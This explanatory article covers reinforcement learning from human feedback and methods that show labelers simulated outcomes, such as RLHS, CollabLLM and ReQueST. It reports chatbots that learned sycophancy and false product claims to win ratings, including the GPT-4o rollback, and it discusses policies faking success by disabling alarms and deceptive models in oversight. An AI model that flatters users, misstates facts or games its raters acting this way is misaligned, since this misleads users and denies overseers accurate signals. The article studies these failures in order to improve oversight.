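# Showing labelers model-predicted consequences before they give feedback

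## Human feedback and the consequences labelers cannot see

Companies train AI assistants partly on human ratings. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce the kind of answer people prefer. But someone who asks for advice, code or a plan mostly cares about what happens once they use it, and the rater usually decides before any of that has happened. One proposed remedy is to have a model predict the consequences of each answer and show the rater the prediction first. Whether this improves the ratings depends on how good the predictions are, how people react to them, and what the assistant learns to do with them during training.

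A labeler is a person, or sometimes another model, that rates an AI system's outputs during training. Some researchers write "rater" or "evaluator" instead. The AI system being trained is called the policy.

### From a comparison to a trained policy

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a labeler picks one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single numerical score. The aim is for answers that labelers would pick to score higher than answers they would reject.

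The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, the probability that a labeler picks A over B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over all the pairs.

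Labelers take no part in the last step. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns by trial and reward) shifts the policy toward answers that score well. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score for straying far from the original model, because the reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike anything the labelers compared. Training today also uses other signals, such as synthetic data based on a company's specification of how its model should behave, but human feedback still plays a central part, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?*.

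None of these steps uses an answer's actual consequences. The formula takes the labeler's choice as its input, and that choice reflects whatever the labeler believed about the future.

### The forecast inside a rating

Suppose a customer asks an AI shop assistant whether a cheap television will run console games smoothly at 120 frames a second. The product listing does not give the refresh rate. The assistant could answer with a confident yes, or it could point out that the rate is missing and recommend a more expensive set whose listing includes it.

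Suppose the cheap set is worth 10 to the customer if it works and −6 if it does not (a return, a wasted weekend), while the more expensive set is certain to be worth 7 after its price. A labeler who is 95% sure after reading the confident answer that the cheap set works will value that answer at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 6 = 9.2 and prefer it. If sets of this kind work only 40% of the time, the answer is worth only 0.4, so the labeler has picked the wrong answer despite judging the customer's interests correctly.

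In general, a labeler who rates an answer $y$ by its consequences is estimating

$$\hat V(y) = \sum_o q(o \mid y)\, u(o)$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $u(o)$ is how good each one is for the person, and $q(o \mid y)$ is the labeler's own belief about how likely it is. Replace $q$ with the real probabilities $p$ and the sum becomes the answer's expected true utility: how well things turn out, as distinct from how satisfied anyone reports being. So the labeler does two jobs at once, predicting and valuing, and reports only the result. A forecast is an attempt to help with the first job and leave the second alone. In the television case it would not even have to be accurate. Any forecast that brought the labeler's belief below about 81% would reverse the choice.

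Adding labelers does not fix this. If a confident tone raises $q$ in nearly everyone, the error favors the more confident response in every comparison. The reward model then learns to score confident responses higher, and the policy learns to sound confident.

For many of the tasks people give assistants, judging a response also means predicting its consequences. A programmer who compares two patches by reading them is guessing how each will behave under load next month. A labeler who compares two travel plans is guessing whether a forty-minute connection is long enough. Rating a limerick requires very little prediction, because it has had most of its effect by the time the labeler finishes reading it.

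### Two cases of approval in the moment

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began a full rollback.

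The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI judged that the update's changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment did not separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data. The company's first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had attributed the failure to too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

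The release decision went wrong in much the same way as the training, because the reward signal and the check on it both measured approval at the moment of reading. Small-scale trials with real users and most of the offline tests had gone well. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who tried it liked it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues offer broader evidence from conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that a conversation will lead users to distorted beliefs, to value judgments that are not really their own, or to actions that do not fit their values. A typical case of the last kind is a user who has Claude write a message to a romantic partner and sends it word for word. Severe cases were rare in the 1.5 million conversations they studied from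 one week of December 2025. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations.

The ratings came from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations between late 2024 and late 2025 in which users had pressed a thumbs button. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. The thumbs-up rate was well below the baseline when the transcript showed signs that a user had then acted against their own values or adopted a value judgment that was not theirs. Some of those users wrote things like "it wasn't me" about messages Claude had drafted.

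The data do not show that the same people changed their minds once the consequences arrived. No user rated a conversation twice, the thumbs apply to whole conversations, and people who press the button are a self-selected group. The drop also comes partly from how Sharma and colleagues identified the harmful cases. Expressions of regret were among the signs they used, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The first result, that users liked the risky conversations more than the average conversation, is more reliable. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says that a core part of the challenge is the gap between how users see such exchanges at the time and how they experience them afterwards.

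The exception was users who had adopted false beliefs and, in some cases, acted on them. They still rated their conversations above the baseline. They had experienced consequences without recognising that a false belief had caused them. This limits how well outcomes can correct ratings, because people have to recognise what caused an outcome before it can correct their rating.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether selecting answers with a reward model reproduces this preference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose the best. Choosing from more answers did not change the rate of disempowering ones much. This is a better result than the raw thumbs data would suggest, but the reward model still did little to reduce that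 rate. The model that graded the answers was noisy, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

### Putting a forecast in front of the labeler

A scheme that shows labelers a forecast has to settle several things, and each of them changes what the resulting label means.

The forecast can come from the policy itself, a separate model, or a simulator. Using the policy takes the fewest extra resources, and it may have the most information about what its own answer involves, but its forecast then affects its own reward. A separate model avoids this problem if its developers train it only for accuracy, though it may have less information. A simulator runs the situation forward, using a physics engine for a robot or a second language model in the role of a customer, and shows the labeler a simulated outcome rather than a statement about one.

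Comparing two answers also requires a separate forecast of what would happen if the customer followed each one. A forecast of what will happen, without that condition, mixes in the chance that the customer ignores the advice. How far ahead the forecasts look also matters. A forecast that ends at the purchase shows a customer happy with a cheap television, but it has to run to the weekend to show whether the games play smoothly.

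Text is the easiest format to produce and can describe almost anything, but the labeler has to guess what probability a word like "probably" means. Video suits robotics because a labeler can see a cup tip over faster than they can read about it, but one clip shows only one possible outcome. A probability such as 40% expresses the uncertainty directly, but the labeler then has to weigh it against the stakes, which people do not always do well.

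Feedback that ignores risk can encourage dangerous actions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, gives an example in his essay *Approval directed agents*. An AI named Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that its human overseer, Hugh, knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying put, so it crosses, because the ratings don't reflect how bad a collapse would be. Christiano suggests that Hugh mark down risky behaviour even when it turns out well, or make the penalty for a wrong crossing much larger than the penalty for needless caution, and preferably do both. A labeler who watched a video of one likely future could miss the risk in a similar way, because the car would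 cross safely in 99 out of 100 videos.

Finally, the labeler can see the forecast before forming any view, or can record a first judgment and revise it after seeing the forecast. The second way takes longer, but it produces two labels, and the difference between them measures how the forecast changed the labeler's judgment, whether that change was for better or worse.

Labelers could wait for the real outcome before rating, which would remove the need for a forecaster. Researchers distinguish foresight feedback, where labelers rate based on their own expectations, from hindsight feedback, where they rate after seeing an outcome. But real outcomes arrive late, sometimes by decades, and by then any harm has been done. They also show the result of only one choice, since a customer buys one television and nobody learns how the other would have worked out. A method named RLHS gets around these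 problems by collecting ratings after a simulated outcome.

A critique resembles a forecast more closely, but it points to a flaw in the output ("this function never handles an empty list"), while a forecast describes an effect ("the nightly billing run will crash on the first customer with no orders"). Labelers who know the system can infer the effect from the flaw, but others may dismiss the flaw as unimportant. Critiques and forecasts still overlap enough that experiments with AI-written critiques provide useful, though indirect, evidence about forecasts.

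### Origins in research on overseeing AI

The idea of helping labelers foresee consequences predates chatbots. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposed that an AI, Arthur, should estimate how highly its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action after long thought, and take the action with the highest expected rating, rather than pursue a goal of its own. Hugh should rate an action higher when he expects better consequences from it. Christiano argued that such a system fails more gently than one with a goal. If Hugh rates carelessly out of apathy, Arthur acts carelessly too, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from its makers.

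Arthur takes an action only when it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so its decisions can be no better than the weaker of the two could make. If Arthur played chess, it would make the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when they are not. Christiano proposed raising this limit by giving Hugh more time, more computing power, assistants, the benefit of hindsight, and advice from Arthur while Hugh is rating. Showing labelers a model's forecast is a modest, practical version of that advice.

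The underlying problem is called informed oversight, and the short article *Informed oversight* states it formally. An agent A produces an output $y$, and an overseer B with a utility function $U$ gives it a reward $B(y)$. For A to have a reason to maximise $U$, the reward has to be as good an estimate of $U(y)$ as A could make. B may fail to provide such a reward even if it is smarter than A, because A may have had thoughts while producing $y$ that B never had. For example, if A solves a sudoku and hands over only part of the grid, B can find other solutions and still be unable to tell whether A's part belongs to one.

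A policy may propose an action that would work for reasons the labeler cannot follow. If the labeler rejects such actions, the policy has no incentive to use what it knows. If the labeler instead approves whatever seems to have worked, the policy has an incentive to fake success. For example, a security assistant that earns reward whenever its owner notices no attack could learn to disable the alarms. Showing the labeler a forecast of an action's consequences can solve this problem only if the labeler has grounds to trust the forecast.

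Those grounds are easier to supply for some forecasts than for others. In the sudoku case, A can reveal the full grid. *Informed oversight* also describes an agent that should produce cat pictures with no hidden messages, and a commenter on the article observes that in this case there is a proof of guilt but no short proof of innocence. Forecasts differ in the same way. A specification sheet can support the claim that a television runs at 120 frames a second, but there is no such sheet to show that a piece of code will never leak customer data.

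*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned assisted evaluation into a research programme. It rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. The user judges outcomes, and the learning algorithm works out which actions caused them. Chatbot labelers, however, see the action, a piece of text, and have to imagine the outcome, so they do part of the work of connecting actions to outcomes themselves.

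Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling for tasks too hard for a person to judge alone. An agent that people have already trained on simpler tasks helps the user evaluate the next, more capable agent. In their example, an agent writes a novel and the helper summarises the plot, checks the spelling, tracks how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. These tasks all describe the novel itself. Predicting an output's consequences is a different kind of help and is harder to check, because the user can't confirm a prediction by reading the output, as they could confirm a plot summary by reading the novel.

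*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes two ways the recursion can fail. The feedback may be too poor to train an accurate reward model, or the models may become deceptive in ways that a person has to catch by inspecting them. Showing labelers a forecast is meant to help with the first problem. It does little about the second, and may make it worse if the deceptive model also produces the forecast.

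By 2025 the general approach was part of Google DeepMind's plans. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the company's strategy for AI as capable as highly skilled people. They expect supervision to get harder as a system's abilities surpass its overseer's, so they do not rely on human overseers alone. The first step in their defence against misalignment is "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help oversee AI. They define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend.

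They distinguish misalignment from mistakes, where the system does not know that harm will follow, and leave mistakes mostly to ordinary safety engineering. The distinction matters for deciding who should make forecasts. In one of their examples of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance and burns it out. If the agent had written a forecast for its labeler, the forecast would have left out this risk too. A separate forecaster with access to the maintenance records could have warned the labeler.

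## Rating after a simulated outcome: the RLHS method

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) extends RLHF with a world model, which predicts how an environment will change after an action. A user, real or simulated, acts on advice from an AI system. The world model predicts what happens next, and the labeler rates the advice only after seeing that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) set out the theory in *RLHS* and tested it on chatbots that advise shoppers. A workshop paper, *RLHS* (2024), came first, and the final version, *RLHS* (2026), was published in July 2026 in the findings volume of a computational linguistics conference.

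### From a conversation to a training signal

In one scenario, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and sees only the prices of three sets ($1,021, $1,816 and $1,486). The chatbot's prompt contains the full specifications, and none of the sets has 8K. The customer asks the chatbot about resolution, then picks a set or buys nothing. The customer then learns from the world model whether the purchase meets the requirement, and only then rates the service.

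A chatbot trained on ratings given before the outcome told this customer that two of the TVs had 8K resolution, and the customer bought the cheaper of the two. After RLHS training, the chatbot said that none of the TVs had 8K resolution, and the customer left without buying one.

To get comparisons for training, Liang and colleagues had a simulated customer deal with two stores and choose the one with the better service. They then trained on these choices in two ways. One was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, as is usual in RLHF. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model and adjusts the policy on the stored comparisons to make each preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

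Either method uses the world model only during labeling. PPO does not simulate the outcomes of new answers, so the reward model has to predict from the prompt and answer alone whether a customer would end up satisfied. This is feasible in the shop because the chatbot's prompt contains the product specifications, which a false claim would contradict. If the prompt lacked the deciding facts, the reward model could learn only general patterns, such as that confident answers about unlisted features tend to leave customers dissatisfied.

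### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues measure how well things go for a person by adding up rewards over time:

$$U(\tau) = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The conversation ends at time $k$, and $\tau$ is everything that happens from then until $N$ steps later. The reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ is how good it is for this person to take action $a_t$ when the world is in state $s_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The paper calls the discounted sum of these rewards, $U(\tau)$, the hindsight value because a person could add it up only after the events.

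Anyone who judges earlier has to average over what they do not know. Let $EU(s, z)$ be the expected value of $U$ when the world is in state $s$ and the person leaves the conversation in state of mind $z$. The foresight value is

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

where $b$ is the person's own belief about the world after talking to the AI. The AI's expected hindsight value is

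$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

where $P^W$ is the world model's belief. Despite its name, this is still a forecast, because nothing has happened yet.

The state of mind $z$ appears in both averages because it affects what the person does. Under either formula, a persuasive chatbot can change which television a customer buys. Under the foresight formula, it can also change how good the purchase looks when the customer gives the rating, because the customer's belief $b$ also depends on $z$.

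In the earlier television example, a confident answer raised the labeler's estimate to 9.2 when the true figure was 0.4. Suppose a world model is also wrong and predicts a 60% chance that games run smoothly instead of 40%. The value is then 3.6, which is too high, but confident wording no longer raises it, whether the chatbot wrote "definitely" or "possibly".

This works only if the world model's forecast does not depend on what the chatbot wrote. A language model given the claim "this set runs at 120 frames a second" would probably predict a happy customer, so the labeler would see the chatbot's claim repeated as an outcome. Liang and colleagues therefore leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt. They conclude that the policy then has no incentive to manipulate the world model's errors. This holds for the wording of an answer, but a policy can still steer customers toward products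 whose outcomes the world model overrates.

Unlike the world model, the labeler sees the conversation, so a charming chatbot can earn a better rating than a curt one after the same purchase. Some of that difference may be fair, since courtesy is part of good service, but it means the rating doesn't measure only the outcome.

The conversation is easy to leave out in a shop because the world model needs only the customer's choice: buy A, B or C, or buy nothing. When a user asks for a software patch or a letter to a landlord, they use the policy's text directly, so a world model can't predict the effects without that text as input. A developer could remove some of the persuasion from a patch by passing on only the code, without the comments or covering explanation, but a letter has no such parts to remove.

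### How far ahead the simulation has to run

A simulation has to stop somewhere, and some consequences come later. Theorem 1 in *RLHS* limits how much this can distort a comparison. It assumes a labeler who sees $N$ steps of each future and chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, with a factor $\beta$ for how reliably they pick the one with the higher return. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the full returns of the two futures, with no cut-off, the probability that the labeler picks the first lies in the range

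$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(R_1 - R_2 \pm \varepsilon_N)\big), \qquad \varepsilon_N = \frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible rewards in a single step.

The error term $\varepsilon_N$ is the largest difference that the unseen steps could make. At any step $t$ after the cut-off, the rewards in the two futures can differ by at most $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$, which the discount multiplies by $\gamma^t$. These discounted bounds form a geometric series, which sums to $\varepsilon_N$ from step $N+1$ to infinity.

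Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, a range of 2. The error term is then $0.9^{21} \times 2 / 0.1$, or about 2.19, for $N = 20$, and about 0.09 for $N = 50$. If two futures are equally good in the long run and $\beta = 1$, a labeler who sees 20 steps might pick the first with any probability from 10% to 90%. With 50 steps, that probability is between 48% and 52%.

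The theorem covers the error from ending the simulation early, but not the simulator's mistakes, because it assumes the steps the labeler sees are correct. If the world model has the wrong refresh rate for a television, a longer simulation will still show games running smoothly when they would stutter in reality. For something like a retirement plan, a longer simulation shows the labeler more of what happens but gives the world model more chances to go wrong. The shopping experiments hardly test the theorem, because the outcome that matters comes in one step, when the customer learns whether the item has the required feature.

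### Results with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues built three settings in which a chatbot gives advice: a marketplace, restaurant recommendations and online courses. Each setting has ten categories, such as laptops, Japanese restaurants or data science courses. Every option has a price and eight attributes, each listed as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot sees all of this information, but the customer has to ask about the attributes. In some marketplace scenarios, the customer can't see the prices either.

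Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open-weight models from Meta, served as the chatbots. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, who talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy and chose between the two stores. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each chatbot, using 10,000 for training and the rest for validation. Collecting each set took more than two days, with the larger model running on four graphics processors.

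They scored each shopping trip in the marketplace with a simple formula for true utility:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the item lacks the required feature} \\ 1 & \text{if it has the feature and price is no concern} \\ p_{\min}/p_{\text{paid}} & \text{if it has the feature and price matters} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_{\min}$ is the price of the cheapest item with the feature and $p_{\text{paid}}$ is what the customer paid. A customer who pays 1,000 dollars when 800 would have been enough scores 0.8.

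The experiments compared three kinds of feedback. With immediate feedback, the simulated customer rates the service before learning anything about the purchase. With partial hindsight, the customer first gets limited information about the outcome, roughly what a real buyer would learn from owning the item. With oracle hindsight, the customer first gets full information, including facts about the items they didn't buy. The table gives the marketplace results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. The figures come from *RLHS* (Liang and colleagues, 2025), except those for oracle hindsight, which come from an earlier version of the paper dated January 2025.

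| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought a product without the required feature, the only outcome that scores below zero. They would have done better to buy nothing, which scores 0. Yet their satisfaction was close to the maximum, and a company that chose among these chatbots by satisfaction alone would have picked the worst one.

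Partial hindsight raised utility to 0.18. The best possible average is below 1, because in some scenarios no item has the feature and the right advice is to buy nothing. Oracle hindsight added only 0.06 under PPO. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the main problem was that customers mispredicted the result of their own purchase, rather than that they couldn't see everything in the shop.

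Immediate feedback did more damage under PPO than under DPO, probably because PPO keeps generating new answers and rewarding the most pleasing ones, while DPO only reuses stored comparisons. Llama-3-8B showed the same broad pattern as Llama-2-7B.

Llama-2-7B, the chatbot's own model, simulated outcomes less accurately than the 70B model, but customers of the resulting chatbot still had a net gain of 0.12. This result matters most for the wider idea of showing labelers forecasts because it shows that labels can improve even when the forecaster is weak, at least when its errors do not follow the chatbot's claims.

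The training also changed how the models performed on tasks unrelated to shopping. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, accuracy rose above the original model's after RLHS and fell below it after immediate feedback. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up content, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 before the extra training, 0.50 after immediate feedback and 0.58 after RLHS. On text summaries, the scores were 0.58, 0.51 and 0.60, in the same order.

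TrustLLM, a broader benchmark, includes a task on whether particular uses of private data are appropriate, such as a search site collecting social security numbers to rank its results. The original model's score, measured as a correlation, was 0.615. It fell to 0.603 with immediate feedback and rose to 0.664 with RLHS, above GPT-4's 0.634. The gain is surprising because none of the training data concerned privacy. On the two HaluEval tests, RLHS did little more than preserve the original model's performance, and it led immediate feedback mostly because immediate feedback had made the model worse.

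### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues also tested two chatbots with 200 participants. Both were Llama-3-8B models trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Each participant received a shopping task with a required feature, such as 8K resolution. They could ask about the feature, ask about the price or make a decision, and the chatbot's answers had been generated in advance. After deciding, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item had the feature, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it, which gave the regret rate.

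| Measure | Immediate-feedback chatbot | RLHS chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same, slightly favoring the immediate-feedback chatbot, which served them worse. Once they knew what they had bought, its rating fell by more than a point, while the RLHS chatbot's rating hardly changed. The immediate-feedback chatbot had made false statements in 80% of the cases that Liang and colleagues checked, and the RLHS chatbot in none of them.

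These differences are large and highly statistically significant ($p = 4 \times 10^{-8}$ for utility). But the study used only ten shopping scenarios, and everyone who used the same chatbot in a scenario got answers from the same prepared set. The study is therefore strong evidence about how people reacted to those answers, but weaker evidence about how the two chatbots would compare in other scenarios.

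It also made the outcome easy to learn from. The screen showed buyers whether their purchase met the requirement, so they didn't have to work out what had gone wrong or whether the chatbot was to blame. Some of the Claude users described earlier apparently never worked that out.

### Who gave the labels, and what the simulator knew

Llama-3.1-70B, not the human participants, produced all the training labels, including those for the immediate-feedback chatbots, so the fall to −0.71 shows what happens when a model replaces the human labeler. The participants saw actual outcomes, in the sense that the screen showed the true specification of the item they had bought. The experiments therefore do not test the case that matters most for this remedy, in which human labelers read a forecast that may be wrong and their ratings train the policy.

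Liang and colleagues checked whether the model was a good substitute for people. They took ten scenarios from the training data, gave each to 30 participants and compared the majority's preferred store with the model's. The two agreed in all ten scenarios, and the model's actions matched the participants' 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time. The majority view also doesn't show how much the 30 participants differed, and an individual labeler might be much less predictable.

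It is also unclear how much forecasting the world model had to do. In the June 2025 version of the paper, Llama-3.1-70B simulates the outcome. In the January version, "the system provides ground truth information about the outcome" after the purchase. The results for partial hindsight are identical in both versions. The simplest explanation is that Llama-3.1-70B could consult the product table and only had to put the relevant entry into words. This would fit Liang and colleagues' statement that the method needs no privileged information about real outcomes, because the chatbot's prompt contained the same table and only the labeler lacked it.

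If so, the main results show that labels improve when the labeler learns facts about the product that are nearly always correct. The labeler could also have learned these facts by reading the table, and the experiments do not separate the benefit of a simulated outcome from the benefit of knowing more. Only the items with the required feature unspecified had an outcome that anyone had to guess.

Liang and colleagues argue that seeing outcomes can help even a labeler who has all the information. In their example, a user asks for code that fits a curve to some data points. One solution passes through every point and another misses some slightly. A labeler may well prefer the exact fit without realising that it will do badly on new data, which a test would reveal. The argument is convincing, but the outcome here comes from running the code, and for most advice there is nothing comparable to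 run.

*Future-as-Label* (2026), which trains forecasting models on resolved events, points out that a resolved event brings new evidence, while a model judge re-examines information the predictor already had and can pass on its own biases. Similarly, a simulated outcome gives the labeler new information only if the world model has information the labeler lacks, as it did in the shop. Accuracy on past cases is also not enough. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) warns that a model that predicted user feedback with 75% accuracy on old conversations might do worse on the new kinds of answers that training produces.

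Even correct outcomes can leave out what the labeler needs, as one of Liang and colleagues' failure cases shows. A customer who cannot see features or prices wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have adjustable racks and cost $950 and $770 respectively. Option C costs $584, but its listing does not mention the racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight tells the customer that only A meets the requirement, and the customer buys it.

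The statement was false, but the customer would never learn that from experience, because the dishwasher arrives, the racks adjust, and nobody mentions option B. The utility formula barely reflects the problem either, since 770 divided by 950 is 0.81. Liang and colleagues note that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to hide or misstate prices, because the customer learns nothing about the other items. Oracle hindsight would fix this case, but in practice it requires forecasting the outcome of every option the user turned down, which takes more work and gives the world model more chances to be wrong.

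Partial hindsight has a similar gap when the customer buys nothing. In the study with people, non-buyers received no further information before their second rating. If a chatbot had wrongly told them that nothing in the shop was suitable, they could not have found out.

### Scoring a simulated future without a labeler: CollabLLM

Simulated consequences can also train a policy without anyone looking at them. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted assistants that ask useful questions instead of guessing what a user wants. Ordinary RLHF discourages this because it rewards each reply separately, and a question on its own looks less helpful than a finished answer. Their method continues the conversation with a simulated user and scores the reply by where the conversation leads:

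$$MR(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R^*(\text{conversation so far} + m + \text{future turns})\big]$$

The "multiturn-aware reward" $MR$ of a reply $m$ is the average score $R^*$ over several simulated continuations. In these continuations, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays a user with a goal that the assistant cannot see. $R^*$ has three parts. The first measures success at the task, such as whether the final code passes its tests. The second is a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. The third is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the conversation was.

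In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives complete code straight away, but the code also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Another reply first asks how the user wants the text handled. A model that rated the replies only on helpfulness scored the complete code higher. Both replies got a task score of zero at that point, because the first was wrong and the second contained no code. When the simulation ran for two or three more turns, the second reply scored clearly higher, because it led to code that worked.

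Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on document editing, coding and mathematics, and report that its task performance was on average 18.5% better than that of the same model prompted to ask questions. This is a relative gain from a low starting point. With the version behind that average, accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of coding tests passed rose from 11% to 13%. Rewards based on simulated continuations worked better than rewards for the immediate reply, and simulating two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

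In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. People gave these ratings at the end of the session, so the ratings reflect how much they liked the process and the document, but not how the document fared once someone else read it. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but as a side effect it answered 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

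In *CollabLLM*, the simulated user has to read the policy's reply to continue the conversation, so the simulation cannot ignore the policy's text as it can in RLHS. The task score provides some protection against misleading the simulated user, because faulty code still fails its tests even if the user is persuaded that it is fine. The model's rating for engagement has no such check. Without a labeler, someone also has to decide in advance what counts as a good result and how much weight to give each part of it. This is fairly easy for code with tests. But a customer choosing a television may care about the noise, the look of the stand or the trouble of returning it, and a labeler who sees the simulated outcome can consider these even if no formula includes them.

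## Rating predicted trajectories in robotics and games

Robotics researchers trained agents on ratings of simulated outcomes several years before RLHS did so for chatbots. Their main reason was safety. A robot that learns by trial and error has to drive off a cliff, often many times, before it learns to avoid cliffs. If the robot has a learned simulator of its surroundings, a person can watch it drive off a simulated cliff and mark that as bad. The clips people watch show trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.

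### Labeling behaviour that never happened

Much of this work goes back to ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. The algorithm first trains a dynamics model, or world model, on recordings of an agent moving at random. It uses this model to generate short imaginary trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The algorithm trains a reward model on the labels, uses it to help generate new trajectories, and repeats the cycle until the person is satisfied. The agent then acts in the real environment, where it searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward, carries out the start of it and plans again.

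In the RLHS shop, the labeler saw what would probably follow from a piece of advice. In ReQueST, the labeler may see a very unlikely future but isn't asked to judge how likely it is. The labeler provides only the values, $u(o)$ in the earlier formula, and the agent uses the dynamics model for predictions when it plans. The labeler can therefore label an improbable clip correctly, as long as they can tell what it shows.

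Unlikely futures are useful because ordinary ones often don't reveal what a person wants. Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem as an example. Suppose that in every common situation, either one track is empty or the trolley's current track has fewer people than the other. Someone who wants to save the most lives and someone who refuses to divert a trolley towards anyone would then give the same labels. To tell them apart, the algorithm has to show a case with several people on the current track and one on the other.

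The algorithm composes each trajectory $\tau$ by maximising

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J(\tau)$ scores how useful a label would be, $p(\tau)$ is how probable the trajectory is under the learned model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The ideal $J$ would be the value of information, here the improvement in the agent's performance after learning from the label. That is too hard to compute in realistic environments, so Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes and compose one trajectory for each in every round.

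| Query objective | What the algorithm looks for | Why a label helps | Typical clip in a car-racing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, $J_u$ | Steps on which several copies of the reward model disagree | The label is likely to change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
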